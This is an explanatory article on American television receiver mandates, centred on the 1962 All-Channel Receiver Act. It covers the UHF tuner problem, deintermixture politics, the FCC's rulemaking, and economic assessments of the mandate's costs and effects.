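# Receiver-capability mandates: from the All-Channel Receiver Act to digital tuner rules

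## Why television makers left out a tuner that broadcasting needed

A receiver mandate is a legal rule that every new device of a given kind must be able to receive certain broadcasts. It binds the device's manufacturers, not broadcasters or viewers. The United States has imposed two large ones, both on television sets. The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962 lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which allocates broadcast frequencies, require that sets "be capable of adequately receiving all frequencies allocated by the Commission to television broadcasting". Under the Act, the FCC required new sets to receive the upper television band as well as the lower one from the end of April 1964. In August 2002 it used the same Act to require digital tuners, in stages from 2004 to 2007. When a manufacturers' association challenged the digital rule in court, Judge Roberts's opinion in *Consumer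 Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2003) recounted the FCC's view that it faced much the same deadlock that had held back the upper band forty years earlier.

### Two bands and a missing tuner

American television first developed on VHF (very high frequency), the lower band, which holds channels 2 to 13 and ends at 216 megahertz. UHF (ultra high frequency), the higher band, originally held channels 14 to 83, at 470 to 890 megahertz.

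An antenna picks up every station within range, and the tuner selects one channel and amplifies it. The tuner's own circuits add some interference, which viewers see as "snow". UHF tuners are harder to design and add more interference than VHF tuners, as Tamm (1980) explained in a federal appeals court opinion, *Electronic Industries Association Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal Communications Commission*. Sets of the early 1950s normally had only a VHF tuner. An owner who wanted UHF could buy a separate converter, such as the one in the museum sheet *Sylvania Model C32M UHF Converter Box* (2025), but this was an added expense, and many homes also needed a new antenna.

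Until 1952, television makers had no reason to build anything but VHF sets, because the FCC had opened only VHF channels to commercial television. In September 1948, because stations were interfering with one another, the FCC stopped issuing construction permits while it studied how far apart stations had to be. It expected this freeze to last a few months, but a dispute over color television became part of the same proceedings, and the freeze lasted three and a half years. Companies that already held permits kept building stations, and the public kept buying sets. *Television Frequency Allocation Policy in the United States* (Kittross 1979) puts the number of receivers in the country at 741,000 when the freeze began and more than 18.5 million when it ended. None of them could receive UHF without some modification.

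### The 1952 plan and the stations that closed

The FCC lifted the freeze on April 14, 1952, with a table that assigned channels to cities across the whole country. Each assignment only reserved a channel; somebody still had to apply for it and build a station. The economist Webbink, in *The Impact of UHF Promotion*, counts 2,002 assignments in the table, 1,433 of them (about 72 percent) on UHF. Most of the planned growth of American television was therefore on a band that the country's sets could not receive.

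The plan also put both bands in the same cities. VHF signals travel farther, so the FCC spread the VHF channels as widely as it could to reach rural homes. But there were only twelve, and stations had to be spaced far enough apart to prevent interference, so many cities had room for only one or two. UHF filled the remaining places. CBS had objected since 1949 that UHF stations would compete at a serious disadvantage, according to a 1962 Harvard Law Review note, *The Darkened Channels*. DuMont, the weakest of the four networks, drew up its own national plan that kept the bands apart in every metropolitan area but one. FCC Commissioner Robert Jones dissented and told future UHF operators to "buy lots of red ink".

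The majority replied that television was still young enough for UHF to catch up. It also assumed that opening the channels would be enough to prompt manufacturers to build all-channel sets, which could tune both VHF and UHF. *The Darkened Channels* faults the FCC for overlooking the experience of FM radio, which had also needed new receivers. FM had trouble getting established despite marked technical advantages over AM, whereas UHF was technically worse than VHF.

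For a year or so the optimists looked right. The trade newsletter Television Digest (1953) suggested that the days of the VHF-only receiver might be numbered. Then the number of UHF stations began to fall, as Webbink's count of commercial stations on the air each January shows:

| January | UHF stations | VHF stations |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 6 | 120 |
| 1954 | 121 | 233 |
| 1956 | 97 | 344 |
| 1958 | 84 | 411 |
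| 1960 | 75 | 440 |

These totals understate the damage, since new UHF stations kept opening while others shut. Kittross reports that 165 commercial UHF stations went on the air between July 1952 and April 1959, and that 90 of them had shut down by the end of that period. Only 6 of the 333 VHF stations that opened in the same period had shut down. Three quarters of the UHF stations that operated during 1957 lost money that year, while nearly two thirds of VHF stations made a profit.

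### No audience, no programs, no sets

After repeated hearings, Congress accepted the explanation that UHF's small audience kept itself small. Commercial stations depended on advertisers, who paid for audience, and few homes could receive UHF, so UHF stations earned little. The networks preferred VHF affiliates for the same reason, which put the most popular programs on VHF. Households with decent VHF reception then had no reason to pay extra for UHF. In 1962, UHF penetration, the share of households with a set that could receive UHF, was still only about 7 percent.

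Economists would call this a coordination failure, in which each party waits for the others to move first and all remain worse off than if they had acted together. Each party's choice was reasonable. A UHF station that spent heavily on programs, for example, would have been buying shows that most people in its city could not watch.

Differences between cities give some support to this account. By 1954, according to *The Darkened Channels*, some UHF stations were doing well in communities with a single VHF station, while those that faced two or more VHF stations were running large deficits. The UHF equipment was no better in the first group of cities, but families there had more reason to buy it because they could get only one station without it. The comparison is rough, since places with few VHF channels also tended to be smaller, but the difference is hard to explain by bad UHF technology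 alone.

It is less clear that widespread UHF television would have been better. Webbink complains that Congress never considered whether the public interest might be better served by not helping UHF stations at all. If most viewers were content with two or three VHF channels, the empty UHF band wasted frequencies, but viewers were not trapped in a situation they wanted to change.

### The maker who adds the tuner alone

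Set manufacturers had a further problem, separate from the circle. Even a manufacturer convinced that UHF would be good for television and for set sales in the long run would have hesitated to put a UHF tuner in every set, because its rivals could leave the tuner out and charge less. Television Digest (1962) quoted a January 1962 New York Times editorial that made this point: "no single manufacturer is likely to push sets costing considerably more than its competitors'".

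RCA's conduct is the best evidence that manufacturers were under real pressure to leave out UHF tuners. RCA made UHF transmitters, promoted all-channel sets, and had so far put both tuners in every color set it built. In March 1956 an RCA witness named Engstrom told a Senate committee that the price gap between VHF-only and all-channel black-and-white sets had shrunk from $50 or $60 to $25, as Broadcasting Telecasting (1956) reported. Yet all-channel sets had fallen from 19.9 percent of the industry's production in 1954 to 15.2 percent in 1955. Engstrom said that RCA, too, would now have to plan VHF-only color sets, given "the competitive picture". If color buyers behaved like black-and-white buyers, about four fifths of RCA's color sets would lack UHF tuners.

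The manufacturers' trade association denied that there was anything to correct. Its executive vice president, James Secrest, wrote in 1962 that the industry was so competitive that if the public wanted a washing machine attached to a television set, some manufacturer would make one. He was right about features in general, because a company gains customers by adding something they want at a price they will pay. Adding a feature puts a company at a disadvantage only when buyers value it at less than it costs them. Most buyers in the 1950s valued a UHF tuner at less than its cost because there was so little on UHF to watch.

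The coordination failure contributed to the manufacturers' problem, but the two were distinct. Makers would have added the tuner without a law if good UHF programs had arrived some other way, and stations could have kept failing even if a law put a tuner in every set.

### A worked example

In an invented example, ten makers each sell 100,000 television sets a year at $200 and earn $20 per set, or $2 million each. A UHF tuner adds $20 to the cost of a set, and a maker that includes one charges $220, so it still earns $20 per set. Buyers see little on UHF that they want to watch.

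If one maker adds the tuner alone, it loses 60,000 customers to cheaper rivals and earns $20 on each of the remaining 40,000 sets, or $0.8 million. If it kept its price at $200 instead, it would earn nothing. If all ten makers add the tuner, no cheaper set is on sale. A few households put off buying, and each maker sells 95,000 sets for a profit of $1.9 million. If nine add it and one holds out, the holdout has the only $200 set, sells 150,000 and earns $3 million.

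| One maker's profit | The other nine leave the tuner out | The other nine add it |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves the tuner out | $2.0 million | $3.0 million |
| It adds the tuner | $0.8 million | $1.9 million |

The maker earns more by leaving the tuner out, whatever the other nine do. An agreement among the ten to add it would not last, since each could gain by breaking it. A rule that binds all ten removes the option of leaving the tuner out, shown in the upper row of the table. Each maker then adds the tuner and earns $1.9 million, without fear that a rival will undercut it.

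A maker might still oppose such a rule because, on the same figures, its profit would fall from $2 million to $1.9 million. The rule would leave makers better off only if new UHF stations eventually made a television worth more to the public. If sales rose to 110,000 sets each, profits would reach $2.2 million. The Times editorial predicted such a boon for the industry, but makers could not be sure it would come.

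At $20 a tuner and 950,000 sets a year, buyers pay $19 million for the tuners, whether or not they ever watch a UHF channel. In June 1962, tuner manufacturers expected mass production to cut their costs by about 10 percent, according to Television Digest (1962), which would lower the price in this example to $18.

The FCC had considered the remedy years before Congress adopted it. In a 1956 report, printed in Television Digest (1956), it wrote that restricting interstate trade in sets without UHF might prove necessary, but declined to recommend any specific legislation.

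### What a rule on makers leaves alone

A tuner requirement addresses only one part of the problem, the new sets on sale, and does not improve the signal that reaches the house. The FCC let UHF stations transmit at up to 1,000 kilowatts, compared with 316 for VHF, but until 1954 nobody could supply equipment for even 200 kilowatts on UHF, and the first station to reach 1,000 did so in the last hours of that year. Kittross notes that even at full power from a 1,000-foot antenna, a UHF station's usable signal reached 59 miles, compared with 63 to 70 for a VHF station. DuMont had also warned that UHF came in poorly among tall buildings and in rough terrain. Long after every new set had a UHF tuner, the federal appeals court in *Malrite of New York v. Federal Communications Commission*, citing financial data for 1978, still described UHF as the least profitable part of television and attributed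 this partly to inferior reception.

A tuner also doesn't give a station better programs. Under the 1952 plan, only 33 of the 100 largest markets had more than two VHF channels, and in most of the top markets with just two, CBS and NBC had taken both. A tuner rule could add thousands of potential viewers for a UHF station in such a city, but the station could still have no popular network shows to offer them.

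A rule on new sales also does not change the installed base, the devices already in use. If households in the worked example own ten million sets and replace 950,000 of them a year, the rule reaches fewer than a tenth of the sets in its first year and takes more than five years to reach half. The real backlog was larger. The industry had kept adding VHF-only models to the 18.5 million receivers of 1952, and these models made up at least four fifths of its output from 1953 to 1955. A UHF station that opened the day a mandate took effect would therefore need enough money to survive several years of small audiences. Broadcasters could see this. When the requirement began in the spring of 1964, the advertising trade magazine Sponsor (1964) reported no rush of applications for UHF channels, and companies that already held construction permits were moving slowly.

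## How Congress came to require UHF tuners in 1962

In the 1950s the FCC tried to help UHF mainly by reassigning channels rather than by changing television sets. Under this policy, called deintermixture, every station in a city would broadcast on the same band. In an all-UHF city, families needed UHF sets to watch any local station, so all the stations could reach the same audience. The FCC controlled the channel table and needed no new law for this. But deintermixture usually meant taking VHF channels away from cities that wanted to keep them, and Congress gave the FCC power over television sets in 1962 largely to end deintermixture.

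### Separating the bands one city at a time

UHF broadcasters began asking for deintermixture soon after the 1952 plan took effect, and the FCC at first turned them down. In June 1956 it adopted "selective" deintermixture, considering one area at a time. According to *The Darkened Channels*, the FCC would remove a VHF channel only if at least one UHF station was operating in the area, a reasonably high share of local sets could receive UHF, and the terrain suited it. The removal also had to improve competition without leaving a significant number of people with no television.

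By the spring of 1962 the FCC had decided to make only six cities all-UHF, had completed the change in three, and had refused petitions covering twelve others. Its criteria favored places where UHF was already fairly strong. Each of the six cities had at least two UHF stations on the air, while New Orleans, which had one and arguably needed more help, did not qualify. In February 1957 the FCC decided to make the area around Albany, New York, all-UHF because four fifths of the television homes there could already receive UHF, but six months later it reversed itself and gave the area three VHF channels.

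Even a firm decision could stall, because a VHF station had a right to a hearing before the FCC moved it. The FCC decided in 1957 to make Evansville, Indiana, all-UHF, but the hearing lasted until 1961, and the final ruling was still pending a year later.

Newton Minow, who became FCC chairman in March 1961, tried again on a larger scale. That July the FCC proposed to remove the only commercial VHF station from each of eight areas. Its *28th annual report* (1962) lists them as Madison, Rockford, Hartford, Erie, Binghamton, Champaign, Columbia (South Carolina) and Montgomery. ABC, the weakest of the three networks, had the most to gain because it lacked outlets in cities with only one or two VHF stations. An ABC vice president told Congress that the changes would give four million viewers full service from all three networks for the first time.

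The people who stood to lose a station were easier to organize. Because UHF signals had a shorter range, moving a station to UHF could cut off farms and small towns at the edge of its coverage. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1962) reported that the Association of Maximum Service Telecasters, made up mostly of VHF stations, calculated that 68,305 square miles would lose a usable signal from at least one station and that 8,675 would have none left. The association had a stake in the outcome, and the FCC hoped that translators, small relay transmitters, would fill such gaps. But the fear of losing service was widespread. Opponents of the Madison change delivered a petition with 32,000 signatures, and about 100 members of Congress filed comments with the FCC, all opposing deintermixture.

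A federal appeals court had also held, in a case about moving a transmitter, that bringing a third service to 100,000 people did not justify leaving 900 with none.

It was also doubtful how much the policy could achieve even if it succeeded. Peter Steiner, an economist at the University of Wisconsin, pointed out in comments filed for one of the threatened stations that more than 80 percent of markets were already all-VHF. Deintermixing a few mid-sized cities would do nothing for those markets, and Steiner thought only nationwide use of UHF would help them.

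### Commissioner Lee's all-UHF plan

Commissioner Robert E. Lee wanted to go much further and move all television to UHF. The FCC had endorsed this idea in the 1956 report that introduced selective deintermixture, calling a complete shift to UHF the best long-run solution. The shift would put every station on an equal footing in a band with far more room for growth. *The Darkened Channels* argues that it would also have made a law requiring UHF tuners unnecessary, because if the FCC had set a date for the shift far enough ahead, buyers would have demanded sets that could receive UHF, and most VHF-only sets would have worn out before the change.

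The FCC never set a date. In 1959 it turned to the opposite idea, a VHF band of fifty channels, which depended on obtaining frequencies from the military and other government users. The government's defense mobilization office ruled this out in August 1960, citing national security and expense. That left UHF as the only place for new stations, and Lee kept arguing for moving all television there.

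The main technical objection was UHF's limited coverage. The Television Allocations Study Organization, an industry research group formed at the FCC's request, had found that reception began to fail much closer to the transmitter on UHF than on VHF. Lee replied that the group's figures reflected the average power and tower height of existing stations, and that UHF stations were too poor to build good transmitters. He produced his own study, which showed far greater UHF coverage. His point about averages was fair, but UHF still had trouble in rough terrain. Congress had given the FCC $2 million to test UHF among New York's tall buildings, but the results were not yet in.

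Lee had some allies outside the industry. The American Civil Liberties Union favored a gradual change to all-UHF television because it would allow more varied programs, and police and other public safety radio users wanted the VHF frequencies for themselves. But Minow told a House committee in March 1962 that the other six FCC commissioners wanted to keep all 82 channels, as Broadcasting (1962) reported. Lee supported a law on receivers but told a meeting of engineers in February 1962 that its benefits might take a "lifetime" to develop, according to Television Digest (1962).

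### The hearings of February and March 1962

The receiver bill went before a Senate subcommittee in February and a House committee in March. The FCC brought the senators a lighted map showing 107 UHF stations in operation out of 1,441 assignments. It also set up four television sets so the senators could judge UHF pictures for themselves, and they watched the end of John Glenn's orbital flight on them. The FCC argued that a UHF tuner in every new set would gradually give UHF stations an audience, which would encourage people to build more of them. It said this would happen nationwide without any existing station having to move.

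Most established broadcasters supported the bill on the condition that VHF stations be guaranteed their channels. Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, agreed that UHF needed the bill but wanted that guarantee, as did the National Association of Broadcasters and the Association of Maximum Service Telecasters. They worried that once most homes had UHF sets, the FCC could more easily abolish VHF by moving every station to UHF without cutting off viewers. The telecasters' lawyer pointed out that the FCC had described the bill as a way of "mitigating" the effect of a wide shift to UHF. Stanton said he got nervous when the FCC talked about deintermixture and all-channel sets at the same time.

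The National Grange, which represented farmers, opposed the bill as it stood because it feared worse service for rural viewers. NBC supported the bill. Television Digest reported that the network's chairman, Robert Sarnoff, disliked making every buyer pay for UHF "whether or not they want-or can use" it, but thought the advantages were greater.

UHF operators wanted deintermixture more than they wanted tuners. William Putnam, who ran a UHF station in Springfield, Massachusetts, and chaired a committee of UHF broadcasters, asked why people who had always opposed a receiver law now supported it. He suspected they meant to make the law meaningless by freezing the VHF channels in place. His committee had already told the FCC that it had little faith in the bill. ABC also supported the bill but warned that it was "not a substitute for deintermixture".

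Educational broadcasters had fewer doubts. Of the 268 channels reserved for education in early 1961, 178 were on UHF. Most of the educational stations on the air concentrated on lessons for schools because few homes could receive them. James Robertson of the National Educational Television and Radio Center told the House committee that people would not give money to such stations unless they could see the programs at home.

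A few witnesses objected to the bill in principle. Payson Hall, head of a company that owned several stations, called it "a serious intrusion upon areas traditionally left to free enterprise". Unusually, he preferred selective deintermixture, at least where there was a concrete shortage of service.

### Set makers divide

At first, nearly all the manufacturers opposed a receiver law. All ten that Television Digest surveyed in September 1961 were against it, and the consumer products division of their trade association, the Electronic Industries Association (EIA), had voted against it with one abstention.

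L. M. Sandwick, the division's staff director, told the senators that the law would add $30, or 14 percent, to the price of a set, implying an average price of about $214. Minow had reportedly put the increase at about $25, and another commissioner, Frederick Ford, at $15 to $25. The EIA also said that at least half of all buyers would never have reason to use the UHF tuner during the life of the set. Sandwick blamed the failure of UHF on a lack of enterprise among its station operators, and offered a voluntary campaign by manufacturers to help promote the band. Senator Monroney dismissed the offer, saying that Congress had been wrestling with the problem for ten years.

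By then the two largest manufacturers had split from most other set makers over the bill. Zenith, which did not belong to the EIA, told Television Digest that it would not fight the bill. RCA, an EIA member, supported it outright. Together they made more than a third of the country's television sets. RCA owned NBC and had long promoted UHF, so it had reasons to support the bill that most set makers lacked. A law would also relieve it of the competitive pressure it had described to the Senate in 1956.

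In return, RCA's president, Elmer Engstrom, proposed that Congress remove the 10 percent federal excise tax to ease the cost for buyers of all-channel sets. At best this would have offset most of a 14 percent price increase. An RCA vice president, H. Walter Watts, later told the House committee that the aim was to bring the price of all-channel sets into line with that of VHF-only sets. He also asked Congress to limit the FCC's new power to tuners, so the agency could not regulate the rest of a set's design.

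Admiral also wanted tax relief, but it opposed the bill. It favored moving all television to UHF after three years, with no excise tax on all-channel sets in the meantime. This plan was attractive to a manufacturer because buyers would then need the UHF tuners they were paying for. Most set makers still opposed the bill in April, when the House committee approved it, according to Television Digest's *Skids Greased for All-Channel Bill* (1962). The Act that Congress passed contained no tax relief.

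### The FCC gives up deintermixture

Members of Congress had already introduced nine bills to stop the FCC from taking VHF channels out of the eight areas. Broadcasting's *House Unit Sets Hearings* (1962) noted that five of them also contained the receiver rule the FCC wanted. A possible trade was therefore clear before the hearings began. In early February, Television Digest reported that there was every sign the FCC would drop its plan for the eight areas in exchange for the law, and that powerful VHF owners supported the law for this reason. Senator John Pastore, who chaired the Senate subcommittee, advised Minow to consider a compromise.

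The House hearing opened on March 5 with about twenty congressmen defending VHF stations in their districts. Robert Hemphill of South Carolina told Minow that the FCC had done his people "a great disservice" by even proposing to take away Columbia's channel. Then the committee's chairman, Oren Harris of Arkansas, asked whether the FCC would put off deintermixture for "five, six, or seven years" to see what a receiver law achieved. Minow held a hurried conference with three other commissioners who were in the room, then replied, "The principle of a moratorium sounds very fruitful, very promising," according to Broadcasting's *Is the FCC ready to take half a loaf?* (1962).

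Minow refused only a clause forbidding deintermixture, saying the FCC needed flexibility. Harris also doubted that such a ban belonged in a bill about television sets. Stanton would have preferred the ban but said that "a compromise is better than nothing". Later that month the FCC agreed to an indefinite moratorium on deintermixture in the eight areas if Congress passed the bill. This removed most of the serious opposition in Congress, according to *The Darkened Channels*. The House committee left the promise out of the bill, and both the committee and the broadcasters accepted the FCC's word.

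The House passed the bill by 279 votes to 90. Broadcasting's *One up, one to go* (1962) predicted more difficulty in the Senate, where some members objected to the government telling manufacturers what to make, but the Senate passed it too. President Kennedy signed it on July 10, 1962, and the FCC closed the eight cases on September 12.

The promise did not cover Evansville, Indiana; Bakersfield, California; or Peoria and Springfield, Illinois, where the FCC had already begun moving to take VHF channels away. Ten days after Kennedy signed the Act, the FCC reaffirmed its decision to remove Springfield's VHF channel.

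Under this bargain, VHF stations kept their channels, and set buyers, whom no industry witness represented, paid for the tuners. UHF operators lost deintermixture, the remedy they had ranked first, and gained one that would work only as fast as households replaced their sets. Congress chose the tuner law because it took no channel away from voters or station owners, not because anyone had shown that it would help UHF more than deintermixture would.

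Even so, the FCC probably lost little by giving up selective deintermixture, which had changed three cities in six years and could never have reached most of the country. *The Darkened Channels*, written while the bill was before Congress, recommended trying the receiver law first because it was cheaper and less disruptive, and separating the bands nationwide if the law failed.

### What the Act lets the FCC require

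The Act added two sections to the Communications Act of 1934. One of them, Section 303(s), authorizes the FCC to require that television sets be "capable of adequately receiving all frequencies" allocated to television, but does not itself require anyone to build a UHF tuner. The FCC had asked for wider power to set "minimum performance capabilities", but almost every witness thought this too broad, and Minow conceded the point. The word "adequately" stayed in the bill, and the FCC and the manufacturers later went to court over how good a tuner it allowed the FCC to require.

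The requirement applies to sets shipped in interstate commerce, or imported, for sale or resale to the public. The other new section, 330(a), prohibits shipping sets that do not comply. A manufacturer that sent VHF-only sets by rail would therefore break the law, but the railroad would not, because the section exempts carriers that only transport the sets.

Congress tied the requirement to shipment because the Constitution lets it regulate commerce between states and with other countries. *The Darkened Channels* saw no serious constitutional difficulty, since that power extends to goods that are harmless in themselves. Under the Act's wording, a company could still build a VHF-only set and sell it within a single state, but it would have had to give up customers everywhere else, which no large manufacturer could afford.

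The EIA's voluntary campaign would have bound only the companies that joined it, and the rest could have undercut them. The Act also bound companies that had made no commitment, including Admiral. It covered imports because Japanese sets were already reaching the American market, and a rule on domestic factories alone would have let foreign manufacturers undercut American ones.

### Choosing the start date

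The FCC still had to decide when the requirement would begin. Television Digest (1962) reported that Minow hoped to settle the date with the industry and avoid a long proceeding, and that he promised the FCC would be "very reasonable". The manufacturers asked for July 1964, and the FCC's staff also considered July 1963.

At a meeting in late August, EIA representatives told the staff that a "crash program" to meet the earlier date would cost up to $4.5 million per manufacturer, according to Television Digest (1962). That figure came from companies that wanted the later date, but an FCC spokesman said he could not imagine imposing such a burden. He added that the FCC also wanted the industry to have the extra year for research on antennas, push-button tuning and other parts. Another reason for delay was that manufacturers designed their models a year in advance.

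The original plan would have barred anyone from shipping a VHF-only set across a state line after July 1964, regardless of when it was made. Distributors could then have sold their remaining stock only within the state where it was stored. The EIA then proposed that the ban instead cover sets manufactured after March or April 1964, so that dealers could keep selling older sets until they ran out. EIA representatives said the change would not affect manufacturers' plans and would greatly help dealers.

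The FCC adopted its rule on November 21, 1962. It gave manufacturers until April 30, 1964, to switch completely to all-channel sets, but said it expected all 1965 models to comply, including those built before that date. The FCC said the rule came out of conferences with the EIA and reflected the views of many set and tuner makers.

The delay increased the number of sets that could not receive UHF. Manufacturers made nearly 3.3 million sets in the first half of 1962, and only 8.35 percent of them could receive UHF. The EIA told the FCC that all-channel sets might reach 20 to 25 percent of output in 1963. If production continued at the 1962 rate and the share stayed in that range until the deadline, manufacturers would have put more than four million additional VHF-only sets on the market in the ten months between July 1963 and the end of April 1964.

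## What the UHF requirement changed and what it cost

When the FCC's tuner requirement took effect in 1964, fewer than one television home in ten could receive UHF. By 1969 more than half could. The number of commercial UHF stations roughly doubled between 1964 and 1970, but fewer than half of them reported a profit in 1968. Viewers gained few new kinds of programs. In 1970 the economist Webbink concluded that the Act had been a mistake and that Congress should repeal it.

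Webbink inferred six congressional goals from the 1962 hearings and committee reports. Three concerned stations: more commercial UHF stations, more educational ones, and larger audiences and profits for those already on the air. The other three were to give viewers more varied commercial programs, more and better educational programs, and local programs from stations in more communities. He judged the goals separately because a law could help stations and still do little for viewers.

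### Sets and stations

Webbink's figures for homes and stations run as follows, with the stations counted each January:

| Year | Television homes able to receive UHF | Commercial UHF stations | Educational UHF stations | Commercial VHF stations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 7.3% | 91 | 22 | 466 |
| 1964 | 9.6% | 88 | 32 | 476 |
| 1965 | 15.8% | 88 | 41 | 481 |
| 1966 | 27.6% | 99 | 49 | 486 |
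| 1967 | 42.1% | 118 | 56 | 492 |
| 1968 | – | 136 | 75 | 499 |
| 1969 | 54.9% | 168 | 97 | 506 |
| 1970 | – | 182 | 105 | 508 |

The requirement caused nearly all of the increase in the share of new sets that could receive UHF. Few could before it took effect in 1964, and nothing else that happened that year would have led manufacturers to put UHF tuners in the rest. All-channel sets also spread faster because Americans were buying more sets, about seven million a year in 1962 and about twelve million by the end of the decade.

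The percentages are generous, however, because they count every home with at least one UHF set, even if the family also kept an old VHF-only set in another room. Kittross estimates that UHF penetration reached two-thirds of homes in 1969, well above Webbink's estimate of 54.9 percent.

Broadcasters moved more slowly than manufacturers. The number of commercial UHF stations did not change during 1964, then grew by 8 to 24 percent a year. The number of commercial VHF stations never grew by more than about 2 percent a year in the same period. In early 1966 only about a quarter of homes could receive UHF, but that share was rising quickly. Sponsor had reported an estimate in 1964 that a UHF station needed about five years to become profitable, so it made some sense to open one before the audience reached its full size.

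### The shortage of VHF channels

Webbink doubted that the tuner requirement explained most of this growth, because VHF channels were running out. By January 1970, commercial stations were using 508 of the 551 commercial VHF assignments in the FCC's 1966 channel table, and educational stations were using 77 of their 107. That left only 73 VHF channels in the whole country, compared with 811 on UHF, so anyone who wanted to start a station increasingly had to use UHF.

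This objection is serious, but the shortage cannot be the whole explanation. Newcomers in many large cities had faced the same choice in the 1950s, when UHF stations were closing. By the late 1960s, UHF stations were opening faster than they closed, so something had made a UHF channel more valuable. The spread of UHF sets is an obvious possible reason. But the number of commercial UHF stations had already begun to recover before the FCC required any tuners, rising from 75 in January 1960 to 91 in January 1963.

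Before-and-after figures can show that UHF stations multiplied after the requirement began, and roughly how long that took, but not how many would have opened without it, because VHF channels were filling up at the same time. Comparing cities would be a better way to estimate the requirement's effect. In the Albany area, for example, most homes could already receive UHF in the 1950s, so the requirement changed much less there than in a city with hardly any UHF sets. If new UHF stations had appeared just as quickly in places like Albany as elsewhere, the requirement would explain little of the growth. Webbink's national totals do not allow this comparison.

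The growth of educational stations is even harder to attribute to the tuner law. Educational UHF stations more than tripled between January 1964 and January 1970, but they had been growing faster than educational VHF stations since 1959. Webbink cites an estimate that federal grants under the Educational Television Facilities Act supplied about 60 percent of all spending on building educational television facilities between 1962 and 1966. The FCC also raised the number of UHF channels reserved for education from 162 in its 1952 plan to 508 in its 1966 plan. Webbink thought the tuner law might have been necessary for educational television to grow, but was certainly not enough.

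### Profits and programs

UHF stations as a group lost money in four of the seven years from 1962 to 1968 and made small profits in the other three. The number reporting a profit rose from 43 in 1962 to 55 in 1965, then fell to 53 in 1968. Because the total number of stations grew faster, the profitable share fell from 57.3 percent in 1962 to 44.9 percent in 1968.

These figures partly reflect the growth in stations. Webbink accepted that a new station would usually lose money for one to three years, so an industry full of new stations will look unprofitable even if the older ones are doing well. The number of stations earning more than $200,000 a year rose from 3 in 1962 to 17 in 1966, then fell to 13 in 1968. Webbink called the difference between 1962 and 1968 negligible, which seems harsh for a fourfold increase, though 13 stations were only about a ninth of those reporting.

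His evidence on programs is stronger. He counted an average of 1.9 commercial stations per television market in 1960 and 2.2 in 1968. That increase could not add much choice, and most stations carried network programs anyway. In 1968, 536 of the 635 commercial stations were affiliates of NBC, CBS or ABC.

Even many more stations would have added variety slowly. Webbink drew on a 1968 study by Herman W. Land Associates, which examined 59 markets and sorted programs into twenty types, such as news, sports and dramatic comedy. Between 6 and 11 p.m., a market with one station offered one type at a time, while markets with five stations offered an average of 3.61 types in any half hour and those with ten offered 6.05. Adding one educational station increased the number of types more than adding two commercial ones.

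Local programming barely changed. Another survey cited by Webbink found that 56 commercial stations carried about sixteen hours of local programs a week in both 1962 and 1967. Stations without a network carried more than affiliates did, but local programs generally lost money.

Counting program types misses some of what UHF offered. Webbink himself noted that the Land study put westerns, war stories and detective series in one category. The study's categories also did not distinguish programs by their intended audience. In 1964 the magazine Sponsor described WOOK-TV, on channel 14 in Washington, as the only television station in the country aimed at Black viewers. Sponsor also reported plans for a UHF station in Paterson, New Jersey, to serve nearly a million Spanish speakers in the New York area. A comedy in Spanish would not have raised the count of program types if another station was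 showing one in English, but it would have mattered a good deal to viewers who spoke only Spanish.

### What set buyers paid

Forecasts in 1962 had put the price increase at $15 to $30 per set, but the FCC said in 1965 that the law had not affected retail prices. Webbink thought this claim came from a misunderstanding of how the price index for television sets was put together, and that it was reasonable to assume an increase of at least $10.

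He multiplied $10 by 55 million sets, his figure for sales from 1964 to 1968, and got $550 million. The number of UHF stations on the air, commercial and educational together, had meanwhile risen by 91. He calculated that consumers had paid about $6 million for each new station.

Webbink counted tuner sales through the end of 1968 but used the increase of 91 stations from January 1964 to January 1968, which leaves out stations that opened during the last year of sales. His table shows 80 more commercial UHF stations and 65 more educational ones in January 1969 than in January 1964. With that increase of 145 stations, the cost is about $3.8 million per added station.

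The $550 million figure also looks a little too high. Elsewhere in the study, Webbink assumed that one buyer in ten would have chosen a UHF set without the law, and on that basis put the extra cost at $85 million to $110 million a year. The five-year total would reach $550 million only if the extra cost had been $110 million every year. If the 55 million sets are total sales, excluding the tenth that would have been UHF sets anyway reduces the total to $495 million.

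| Spending on tuners | Added UHF stations | Spending per added station |
|---|---|---|
| $550 million | 91, to January 1968 | $6.0 million |
| $550 million | 145, to January 1969 | $3.8 million |
| $495 million | 145, to January 1969 | $3.4 million |

Other assumptions would push the figure back up. If half of the 145 stations would have opened without the law, the cost per station the law produced was about $6.8 million. A tuner price of $20 instead of $10 would double any of these results.

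Webbink's main point still holds after the corrections. Even on the lowest figure in the table, set buyers spent more on tuners for each added station than it would have cost to build one. He estimated that a small black-and-white station cost about $300,000 to build and a full-color one between $1 million and $2 million.

Spending per added station is an imperfect measure of what buyers got for their money. The tuners also enlarged the audience of existing UHF stations, and a set sold in 1968 could receive stations that opened years later. Over the life of a set, $10 was probably a good bargain for a family that gained a channel it liked, but a family with no UHF station within range paid it and got no benefit.

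Webbink thought the UHF frequencies were a larger cost than the tuners, because mobile radio and other services could have used them. To show how valuable broadcast frequencies were, he treated any profit above a 20 percent return on a television station's tangible property as payment for its channel. Such profit totaled at least $290 million for commercial television in 1966.

That figure is of little use for judging UHF, however, because it measures the profits of the whole industry. VHF stations dominated the industry, and UHF stations were barely profitable as a group. The FCC had also set the UHF band aside for television ten years before the Act. At most, the Act made it harder to give the band to other users, and the FCC still gave up some of it. By January 1978, according to Quello (1978), an FCC commissioner, mobile radio users were sharing the seven lowest UHF channels and the upper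 part of the band.

### Paying stations directly, or using cable

Webbink argued that if Congress wanted more UHF stations, it should have subsidized them directly with tax money. He suggested granting each new station $300,000 a year. At that rate, supporting 145 stations for five years would have cost $217.5 million, less than half of what buyers spent on tuners.

But a subsidized station in 1964 would have reached fewer than one home in ten. Webbink answered that people who wanted UHF could still buy a tuner. The grants would therefore have had to fund programs good enough to persuade people to buy one, and nobody knew whether $300,000 a year would be enough. Congress would also have had to keep approving the money, whereas set buyers paid for tuners without seeing a separate charge.

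He liked cable television best of the alternatives. A cable company could pick up stations 100 or even 200 miles away with a tall antenna and send as many as forty programs to its subscribers by wire. He cited an estimate by the economists Barnett and Greenberg that wiring a city of 100,000 homes for twenty channels would cost $60 per household. Another study's estimate was $170 or more. Both figures were many times the price of a tuner, but cable would have given each household far more channels with less interference.

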